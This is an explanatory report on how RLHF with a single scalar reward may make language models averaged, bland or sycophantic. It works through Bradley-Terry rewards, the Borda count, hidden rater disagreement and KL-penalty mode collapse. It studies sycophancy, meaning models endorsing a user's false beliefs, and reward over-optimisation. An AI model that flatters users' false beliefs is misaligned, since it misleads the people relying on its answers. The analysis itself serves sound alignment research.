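# Does training on a single scalar reward make AI models bland, agreeable and averaged?

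## What a single reward is, and three complaints about it

Developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn language models from predictors of text into assistants such as ChatGPT. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a scalar reward, meaning a single number. Training uses only this number, even though an answer may be accurate, rude, funny and too long at once.

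Critics say that models trained on a single scalar reward take cautious middle positions, use stock phrases and agree too readily with users. Some critics blame the single number, while others blame another part of the training. Some researchers think one number is enough if it is the right one. The dispute is partly about how training produces these behaviors.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that people's behaviour reveals their goals. It credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the version now in use. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also traces the idea to philosophy and optimal control.

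### From text predictor to assistant

The process begins with a base model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, a base model may answer it, add three more questions, or continue with an argument from a forum, because its training text contains all of these. Researchers treat the model as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, called a policy. Each later stage of training changes that distribution.

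The classic recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes its three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them write example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on roughly 13,000 prompts. This step uses no reward, but the model learns the examples' tone and habits, so it can lose some of its range before anyone scores its answers.

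In the second step, the contractors judged answers instead of writing them. Each ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Saying which of two answers is better takes less effort than scoring each one. As Casper and colleagues point out, people find it hard to put a number on the quality of an answer, and one person may give a 7 to an answer that another gives a 5.

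The comparisons then have to become a number, and that is the job of the reward model. OpenAI built it from the fine-tuned language model by removing the last layer, which produces words, and training the rest to output one number for a prompt and an answer. What ties the number to the comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests that dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers A and B with rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B), it states:

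P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, raters should split evenly. If A's reward is higher by 1, raters should choose A about 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 percent. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ) over all the comparisons.

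This formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI set it so that the contractors' own example answers scored zero on average.

Reducing preferences to a single reward loses two kinds of information. The first is who preferred what. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another in only about 73 percent of cases, and the formula treats disagreement as chance. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, that could mean every rater leans mildly towards A, or equally that 73 percent of raters always choose A and the rest never do.

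The other loss concerns strength of preference, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with an example. Type A answers are worth 1, and every rater recognizes this. Type B answers are worth 10, but raters notice this only 40 percent of the time and otherwise judge them worthless. Raters therefore value B at 4 on average, but they prefer A in 60 percent of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry scores A about 0.4 higher. The unremarkable answer thus gets a higher reward than the much better one, even before any reinforcement learning begins.

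The third step is reinforcement learning. The training program draws a prompt, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this step and no new human judgments, because the reward model had replaced the raters.

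Developers have since varied nearly every part of this method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Best-of-N draws N answers from the policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. Verifiable rewards replace the raters with a program that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, or whether code passes its tests. The result of the check is the reward.

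These variants also help diagnose faults, because each removes a different possible cause. If a fault persists under verifiable rewards, the taste of human raters cannot be the whole explanation. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, included best-of-N in their experiments for a similar reason. It uses the same reward model as RLHF but no reinforcement learning, so comparing the two methods can help separate the effects of the reward model from those of reinforcement learning.

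### Reward, minus a charge for moving away

A policy that chased the reward alone would soon find answers that the reward model overrates. Without some restraint, language models in this kind of training often end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore has two terms:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the starting model (usually the result of supervised fine-tuning), and y is π's answer to the prompt x. The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the policy's answers, which training is meant to increase.

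The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the policy's own answers. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and becomes large when the policy favours answers that the starting model would hardly ever have produced.

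*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) splits this penalty into two effects. The penalty favours text to which the starting model gives a high probability, which keeps the language fluent. It also favours text to which the policy itself gives a low probability, which acts as an entropy bonus by rewarding the policy for spreading probability over many answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper on which InstructGPT built, gives this bonus as one of the penalty's two purposes, saying that it deters the policy "from collapsing to a single mode". So the standard objective already contains a term that protects variety. But it protects the variety of the starting model, so if supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed the answers, the penalty does not widen them.

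How much protection there is depends on the weight β. Suppose a prompt has four good answers and the starting model gives each a quarter of the time. A policy that always gives the same one has a KL divergence of log 4, or about 1.39. Suppose also that raters prefer that answer to each of the others 73 percent of the time, a reward lead of 1. Giving it every time then raises the expected reward by 0.75. With β at 1 the charge is 1.39 and the move does not pay. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the charge is 0.07 and the move pays more than ten times over. (The best policy under this objective lies between the two extremes, and has an exact formula.)

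A small β therefore means a weak penalty and strong optimisation. This report uses β in that sense from here on, as does Lambert. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) instead multiplies the penalty by 1/β, so a large β means strong optimisation, and its β of 20 would be 0.05 in the notation above. The paper also uses "base" for whatever model the optimisation starts from, which need not be a model fresh from pretraining. Both differences matter when comparing results across papers.

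According to Lambert, many recipes for training reasoning models on verifiable rewards drop the penalty, which amounts to setting β to zero. The penalty is less necessary there because a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, but dropping it also removes the entropy bonus.

### Averaged, bland, agreeable

People tend to group complaints about the resulting models together. Lambert mentions hedging, repetitiveness and sycophancy together as signs of over-optimisation, where a policy's score keeps rising after its answers stop improving. But the group includes at least three separate complaints, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

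**Averaged** means that the model gives a compromise between people who disagree. Asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre, it recommends "a balanced approach" that neither the cyclists nor the shopkeepers would have written. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. They add that the majority wins where preferences differ. This is a slightly different complaint, because a minority can lose outright without any blending of views. OpenAI's researchers raised the problem themselves in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which says that aligning to the average preference may not be desirable where contractors disagree, and that one might want to give more weight to raters from a minority group when the text affects that group.

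**Bland** means that the model gives the same typical answer nearly every time. For example, when asked ten times to suggest a name for a café, it suggests The Daily Grind nine times. The technical term is mode collapse, which means that a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers when many good ones exist. The model can give near-identical answers to one prompt, or repeat the same turns of phrase across different prompts. Kirk and colleagues measure these two forms separately.

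A model is sometimes right to concentrate on one answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is 90 percent sure the answer to a question is yes. It does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" nine times and "no" once. But for café names, or the sex of the doctors in a hundred short stories, people also want a spread of answers.

**Agreeable** means that the model sides with whoever is asking. For example, a user writes that climate change is a hoax, and the model finds merit in the idea. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model endorses what the user believes or wants to hear even though accuracy or sound judgment calls for a different answer. The user may only imply the belief, as in Shapira and colleagues' example, "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" Their formal measure counts only agreement with a user's false belief.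 It excludes agreement with a user who is right, as well as mistakes on questions that give no hint of what the user thinks.

The first and last of these complaints don't always apply to the same model. Suppose one user believes that rent control works and another believes that it ruins cities. An averaged model gives both users much the same answer, while a sycophantic model agrees with each of them. A single reward permits sycophancy because the reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, and the prompt often reveals the user's opinion. The same reward function can therefore give its top score to "yes" in one conversation and to "no" in the next. So evidence that models flatter people on both sides of a question is poor evidence that they average those people's views.

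Blandness is also separable from averaging. A model could defend the middle position in varied prose, or it could tell the same eccentric joke every time, even though the joke isn't a compromise between different people's tastes.

A symptom alone also doesn't show its cause. The InstructGPT models sometimes answered a simple question by saying there was no one answer, even when the context made the answer fairly clear. OpenAI's researchers suspected this happened because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, so the contractors tended to reward hedging, and the reward model picked it up. Hedging learned this way looks like averaging, but it doesn't require any disagreement among the contractors.

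There are four competing explanations for why models become bland, agreeable and averaged. The first is that a single number cannot represent the disagreements of the people behind it, so fitting it forces a compromise or a majority verdict. The second is that pushing hard towards the highest score narrows a model's answers even if the score is a good one. The third is that raters may prefer familiar text to equally good unusual text, in which case a reward model that accurately reflects their preferences will favour the familiar too. The fourth, from defenders of the single number, is that developers have so far rewarded the wrong things, since a scalar reward can in principle express any goal, including variety and candour.

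## The view that one number hides disagreement

Critics made this argument informally before researchers worked it out mathematically for RLHF. In 2022 the forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* described odd habits of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Asked "are bugs real?", it kept replying that there was no one answer, and it often gave its next word a probability above 99 percent. Untuned GPT-3 continued most prompts in many different ways. A commenter on the post blamed the reward model, calling it a "lowest common denominator" of all the crowdworkers who rate answers. Each crowdworker has tastes and opinions, but developers pool the ratings anonymously, and training fits the policy to one imaginary rater whose tastes nobody fully shares.

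This was a poor example. The post's author later added a correction, citing several sources, that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. It had used the same human feedback data with a method it called "similar but slightly different". The correction also mentions models that did collapse in this way under RLHF, but those cases don't show that disagreement among raters was the reason. The mathematics of reward models supports the commenter's claim better.

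### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. The main example is the rater's identity, but the term also covers a lapse of attention, the day of the week, and the criterion the rater applied.

An answer a has the value u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. The comparisons give only p(a, b), the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers a to b, with indifference counted as half. The reward model must give each answer one score that does not depend on z, so it has to combine the raters' preferences by some rule, even if no developer chose one.

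Combining raters' judgments is harmless if their disagreement is only error. When ten people measure a table and get slightly different lengths, the average is a good estimate of the true length. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) says RLHF has a similar built-in assumption, that aggregating conflicting ratings recovers the true signal. But *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that raters also disagree because a prompt is ambiguous or because they hold different values, and that several answers to one prompt may be acceptable. In those cases there is no single true rating for the average to estimate.

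Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks customers which answers they prefer, including whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content. Suppose 80 percent find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, and the other 20 percent value it at 20. Its average value is then 3.2, so the chatbot should include it. But answers that include it lose 80 percent of comparisons, so the reward model scores them low and the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

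Here a majority overrides a minority without any compromise between them. When hidden context favours the inoffensive answer depends on how the reward model combines its raters' preferences.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

That rule is the Borda count, which takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers:

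BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over all rivals b

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if developers fit Bradley-Terry rewards to unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs of answers, the reward model ranks the answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training looks for the rewards at which the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest, and at that point a small change to any one reward makes no difference to the loss. Working out this condition for an answer a gives:

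average of σ( r(a) − r(b) ) over all b = BC(a)

The left side is the win rate that the rewards predict for a, and the right side is its actual win rate. The individual predictions may all be wrong, but each answer's overall predicted win rate must equal its actual one. Raising r(a) raises every term on the left, so an answer with a higher actual win rate must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry did.

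Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count can also be calculated as an answer's average percentile in the raters' own rankings, which shows why it might favour bland answers. If a rater ranks a hundred answers, the favourite gets the same percentile whether it is slightly better than the runner-up or ten times better, so great enthusiasm adds little to an answer's score. An answer that every rater puts at the 80th percentile outranks one that half put at the top and half in the middle, because the divisive answer averages only 75.

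Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. They also report a classic criticism that it "can systematically advantage bland responses over distinctive ones". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise describes it as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. The commenter's complaint about the lowest common denominator is the same criticism applied to chatbots, and part of it has been proved.

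### How a compromise gets the top reward

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one terse, one florid and one middling. Forty-five percent of raters rank the terse answer first, the middling one second and the florid one third. Another 45 percent rank them in the reverse order. The remaining 10 percent rank the middling answer first and split evenly over which of the others comes second.

When raters compare middling with terse, everyone who loves florid prose chooses middling, and so do the 10 percent, which makes 55 percent. Middling beats florid by the same margin. Terse and florid tie with each other. The Borda counts, leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself, are 0.55 for middling and 0.475 for each of the others. Middling gets the top reward, although only a tenth of raters like it best. Its lead is the logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.20. (How far training magnifies such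 a small lead depends mainly on β.)

Whether this is a bad result depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, which the comparisons don't record. Suppose each rater values a favourite at 10 and a last choice at 0. If a second choice is worth 6, middling averages 6.4 and terse only 4.8, so the compromise is the best single answer. If a second choice is worth 2, middling averages 2.8 and terse 4.6, so terse is better. Raters make the same comparisons in both cases, so middling gets the top reward in both.

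Majority rule would also pick the middling answer here, since it wins both of its head-to-head votes. But the Borda count can favour a compromise even when a distinctive answer would beat every rival head-to-head. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example, which I will restate with a striking answer, a pleasant one and a dull one.

| Answer | Value to raters | Average value | Win rate against striking | Win rate against pleasant | Win rate against dull | Borda count |
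|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking | 10 to 60%, 0 to 40% | 6.0 | tie | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Pleasant | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 40% | tie | 90% | 0.60 |
| Dull | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | tie | 0.33 |

The striking answer has by far the highest average value, and 60 percent of raters prefer it to either of the other two. The pleasant answer still gets a higher reward than the striking one, because nearly everyone prefers it to the dull one. The Borda counts here include a tie of each answer with itself, which doesn't affect the order.

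Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Every rater values an option below 0.8 at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters value an option at twice its number and the other half consider it worthless. Option 1.0 is therefore worth 2 to half the raters and 0 to the rest, so its average value, or expected utility, is 1.0, the highest of any option.

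Option 1.0 has a much less impressive Borda count of 0.55. The raters who love it prefer it to every rival, so its win rate with them is 1. The other raters prefer any option below 0.8, and these make up 80 percent of the rivals. They consider option 1.0 and the remaining 20 percent equally worthless. Each tie counts as half a win, so its win rate with them is 0.1. The Borda count is the average of the two win rates.

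Option 0.79 is worth 0.79 to everyone. The raters who love the high options prefer it to the 79 percent of options with lower numbers. The other raters prefer it to those options and to the 20 percent they consider worthless, or 99 percent in total. The average of 0.79 and 0.99 is 0.89, so the uncontroversial option ranks far above option 1.0.

By the same calculation, any option below 0.8 has a Borda count equal to its number plus 0.1. Option 0.46 therefore outranks option 1.0, even though its average value is less than half as high. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of this kind, its scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average values.

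A single score cannot represent some disagreements. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores can reproduce it, because A would need to score above B, B above C, and C above A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, for general preferences, the probability of such a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of raters grows.

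But a cycle like this one does not make a model bland. Each answer wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same reward, which contains no information about who prefers which answer. The best policy under the standard objective still keeps the three answers in the starting model's proportions.

### Merging criteria

Raters can also disagree because they are judging different things. For some comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer, and for others they judged which was less harmful. When a reward model is trained on both, the criterion is hidden context, because it affects the raters' choices but isn't part of the model's input.

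By the percentile formula, an answer's score is then its average percentile on the two criteria. If half the comparisons concern each criterion, an answer at the 70th percentile for both helpfulness and harmlessness scores 0.70, while the most helpful answer scores only 0.60 if it is at the 20th percentile for harmlessness. A developer may well want that result, but the same arithmetic would also favour a fairly funny, fairly tactful answer over a hilarious, slightly rude one.

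Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of merging preference data by training three reward models, one on helpfulness comparisons, one on harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They then gave each model 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 percent of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7 percent and the combined model in 25.1 percent. On ordinary requests, the combined model picked the answer that raters found more helpful 68.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the helpfulness model and 49.5 percent, no better than chance, for the harmlessness model.

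Merging did cause a failure, but it was the opposite of blandness. In a quarter of the pairs, the merged score was higher for a helpful but dangerous answer than for a cautious one.

The researchers also had to alter the data to get a clear effect. In the original dataset, most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour and most helpfulness prompts were innocent, so reward models trained on the combined data could use the prompt to predict which criterion applied. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. When it labelled by the original criterion instead, it agreed with the human labels only 63 percent of the time, so the new labels were probably noisy too. The experiment shows what happens when the criterion can't be predicted from the prompt. In Anthropic's original data, a single score that depended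 on the prompt could largely separate the two criteria.

Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, argues that a single number also hides the reasons behind a bad rating. A person may dislike an answer because it is false, slow or badly formatted, or because it admits uncertainty when they wanted a quick reply. Parris calls the merging of these different kinds of dissatisfaction into one signal "semantic reward collapse". Training may then fail to distinguish "this was false" from "this interrupted the conversation".

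Parris writes the reward as a weighted sum, R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ, in which each f measures one quality and each w is its weight. Suppose an honest "I don't know" scores 1 for accuracy and −1 for conversational flow, while a confident made-up answer scores −1 and 1. With equal weights, both answers get the same reward. If flow has slightly more weight, the made-up answer gets a higher one. Parris expects training on such a reward to make models hide their uncertainty, and suggests keeping separate scores, including a protected one for admitting doubt.

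Parris presents this conceptual proposal as something to investigate and tests none of its predictions. It also fits poorly with the complaint that averaged answers hedge, since it predicts too much confidence. InstructGPT's contractors seem to have rewarded hedging, and the model hedged. Whether a model is too cautious or too confident apparently depends on what its raters like.

Even when a single comparison doesn't record why one answer won, the dataset as a whole can still show the reason. If false answers keep losing, whether or not they read smoothly, a reward model can learn to give falsehood a lower score. But adding the qualities into one number sets how much of one can offset another, so enough smoothness can make up for some falsehood.

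### When the compromise loses

The Borda theorem concerns how a reward model ranks answers and does not imply that training blends their content. A middling answer can win only if the policy writes one and it has supporters of its own. Without the 10 percent of raters who like it best, the terse and florid camps are equal in size and rank the answers in exactly opposite orders, so each of the three answers wins half its comparisons and gets the same reward. If only 1 percent of raters like the middling answer best, its lead in reward falls from 0.20 to 0.02.

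The compromise also loses when one camp has a clear majority. Suppose 60 percent of raters are in the terse camp, 30 percent are in the florid camp and 10 percent still prefer middling. Terse now has a Borda count of 0.625 and middling 0.55, so the majority's favourite gets the highest reward and the florid camp gets its last choice. The Pell Grant example follows the same pattern. A model that learns from such rewards may be opinionated and unfair without being bland.

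In a narrow range between these cases, the Borda count denies a majority its favourite. With a tenth of raters in the middle, middling keeps the top reward only while neither camp exceeds 52.5 percent. If the camps are 51 and 39 percent, terse scores 0.535 and middling still scores 0.55, although more than half of all raters put terse first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* counts this failure to respect majorities among the defects that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If about a fifth of the terse camp pretended to like middling least, middling would fall to 0.50 and terse would win.

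The result can also depend on which other answers are in the comparison pool. The pleasant answer beat the striking one only because raters so often preferred it to the dull one. If dull answers make up less than a quarter of the pool, the striking answer gets the top reward. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the mix in the pool may reflect how developers sampled it as much as what people want.

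Developers don't always use the Borda count. According to Halpern and colleagues, many reduce the raters' verdicts on each pair to a majority vote before training. The reward model then approximates the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of these contests they win. The striking answer comes first under this rule because it wins both of its contests. The rule can also favour a compromise, since the middling answer wins both of its contests in the original example. *Differential Voting* (2026) designs training losses that correspond to different voting rules. All of these methods still produce a single score for each answer. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score every answer independently, while a real reward model learns from sparse comparisons and has to generalise across prompts.

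Even under the Borda count, disagreement does not always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking matches average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer independently, and the noise meets a mild condition on its shape. An answer with a higher average value then has a better chance against every rival, so it also has a higher Borda count. Ordinary slips of judgment may roughly fit these conditions. The bias towards uncontroversial answers appears when some answers divide raters much more than others, as when option 1.0 divides them and option 0.79 doesn't. The InstructGPT contractors' 73 percent agreement rate doesn't show which situation applies, because the disagreement could have been spread evenly or concentrated on the distinctive answers.

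When the ranking departs from average value, the single number is only part of the cause. If raters gave each answer a numerical value and a model learned to predict those values by least squares, it would still output one number per answer, but that number would converge to the average value and option 1.0 would come first. By contrast, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. Suppose half the raters value an answer at 3 and half at −1, and all of them value its rival at 0. The answer is better on average. If the two halves instead value it at 1 and −3, it is worse on average. The raters split evenly in both cases, so their comparisons are the same.

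Asking for numerical values also has problems, because people use scales differently and an average still doesn't show who dislikes the winner. Counting strong feelings in full would help the students who need the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Other proposals keep more of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a range of possible values, and a method called MaxMin-RLHF takes separate groups of raters into account. The commenter under *Mysteries of mode collapse* suggested labelling each rating with the rater's identity.

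Sometimes the prompt reveals the user's preferences. A model can then give terse answers to a user who mentions loving short ones and florid answers to someone who prefers those, rather than giving both a compromise. Hidden context can therefore help explain why a model compromises when it has no evidence of a user's views, but it explains sycophancy poorly, because sycophancy depends on that evidence.

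## The view that maximising reward narrows the output

Even if all the raters agreed and a reward model captured their judgment perfectly, training on that reward could make a model repetitive, because the surest way to raise an average score is to give the best-scoring answer every time. Researchers who hold this view blame maximisation for the sameness, so they would expect it with a good reward as well as a bad one.

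### Why one answer is enough

Without a KL penalty, training tries only to raise the expected reward:

E[ r(x, y) ] = Σ π(y) · r(x, y), summed over all answers y

The average reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers. Moving one percentage point of probability from an answer worth 5.0 to one worth 5.1 raises the average by 0.001, and the last such move adds as much as the first. The best policy therefore gives the top answer every time.

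Suppose a reward model gives the café name The Daily Grind 5.1 and nine other names 5.0 each. A policy that picks evenly from the ten averages 5.01, while one that always suggests The Daily Grind averages 5.1. People might happily give up 0.09 for the variety, but the reward model scores each answer separately from the policy's other answers to the same prompt, so The Daily Grind gets 5.1 however often the policy suggests it. If all ten names scored 5.1, any mix of them would be optimal, including suggesting the same name every time.

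Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse" and distinguish it from two more familiar faults. Poor exploration can make it worse but doesn't cause it, since the optimum would be the same if training sampled every possible text equally often. A faulty reward isn't the cause either, because a perfect reward also has a highest-scoring answer. They concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one, but argue that even then a full distribution lets developers measure how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor.

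### The best policy under a KL penalty

With the KL penalty written out as a sum and the prompt x left out, the standard objective is:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The penalty makes each further increase in an answer's probability more expensive than the last, so concentrating everything on one answer no longer has to pay. To find the best policy, consider raising π(y) by a tiny amount. J then changes at the rate:

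r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − β

At the best policy this rate must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would raise J. Setting the rate equal to a constant and rearranging gives:

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

Taking exponentials, and dividing by a number Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1, gives the exact solution:

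π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in much the same way. A proof in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a useful identity:

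J(π) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. Raising J therefore means moving the policy towards one fixed target distribution, which the developer sets by choosing a reward, a starting model and a β.

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics, where it is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and to control theory in the 2000s. The paper notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. In this interpretation, a small β corresponds to very strong evidence.

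In the earlier example, four good answers each start with a quarter of the probability, and one has a reward 1 higher than the others. Under the formula, the best policy at β = 1 gives that answer 47.5 percent of the time and each of the others 17.5 percent. At β = 0.05, it gives any of the other three only about six times in a billion.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but an answer that appears six times in a billion is too rare for anyone to notice.

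### Small leads and old imbalances

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether the target distribution is varied in the first place. They divide the formula for one answer by the formula for another, which cancels Z:

log( π*(A) / π*(B) ) = log( π₀(A) / π₀(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β

If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the first term on the right is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities after training grows exponentially with the difference in reward. If A's reward is 0.1 higher, A is 1.1 times as likely as B at β = 1, 2.7 times at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the ratio has 44 digits. A reward model's scores for two good poems will almost always differ by more than its accuracy warrants, and a small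 β makes the trained model almost certain to produce the higher-scoring poem rather than the other.

The opposite problem arises when A and B have the same reward, as two correct solutions do under a verifiable reward. The last term is then zero, so the ratio stays at its starting value for any β. If the starting model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as the other, so does the best policy. Lowering β makes wrong solutions rarer but doesn't change the ratio between the two correct ones.

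Here "designed to mode collapse" is a little strong. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as diverse only if it gives all the high-reward answers high probability, and this one does not. But the optimum has preserved an existing imbalance between correct solutions without narrowing their range, which suggests that the imbalance came from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

When rewards and starting probabilities both differ, β determines whether the familiar answer or the better one is more likely. In one of the paper's simulations, the better answer had a reward of 1.0 and the familiar one 0.75, but the starting model gave the familiar one nearly seven times as often. The formula makes the two equally likely at β ≈ 0.13, and in the simulation the better answer overtook the familiar one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. Both answers are common when β is near 0.13. At β = 0.01, the better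 one is about ten billion times as likely as the familiar one.

Other researchers suspect that the kind of KL divergence used in the penalty narrows the output. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls the usual version, reverse KL, "mode-seeking" and says its alternatives have been neglected. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own answers, so dropping one of the starting model's answers adds little to the penalty. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, so dropping any of them adds a lot. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible policy can match a varied target with either version, and that the shape of the target is what matters.

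In the example with four answers, at β = 0.05, the paper's formula for the forward penalty gives the favourite about 96 percent of the probability and each of the others about 1.2 percent. This supports both sides, because one answer still dominates but a user who asked a hundred times would probably see the others. Equally rewarded answers keep their starting imbalance under either penalty.

### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

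The formula also shows what happens to disagreement among raters. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two answers, A and B, where a share p of raters prefers A. Under Bradley-Terry the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, log( p / (1 − p) ). Putting that into the ratio above gives:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

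Training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is usually between 10 and 100. The result also applies to DPO, because DPO has the same optimal policy.

For a 60/40 split the odds are 1.5. At β = 1 the power is 1, so a policy that started out giving the two answers equally often ends up giving them 60 and 40 percent of the time, matching the raters' split. At β = 0.1 the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the split is roughly 98/2. The table shows the leading answer's share when the starting model gives every answer equally often. The last row covers the earlier example of terse, florid and middling answers, where middling had a reward lead of 0.20.

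| Raters' preference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 between two answers | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 60/40 between two answers | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
| 80/20 between two answers | 80% | 99.9999% | nearly 100% |
| Middling, against terse and florid | 38% | 79% | 96.5% |

The last row connects this view to the argument about disagreement. The Borda count gives middling, the compromise, the top reward, but at β = 1 terse and florid each still appear 31 percent of the time, so a user would hardly call the model averaged. Strong optimisation magnifies middling's slight lead until nearly all the output is middling.

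Slocum and colleagues also apply their result to word choice. They argue that even if a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, the trained model will use one of them nearly all the time. The first row of the table suggests that this happens only when β is very low. An exact tie stays a tie, and a 51/49 preference rises to only 60 percent at β = 0.1 and reaches 98 percent at a β of about 0.01.

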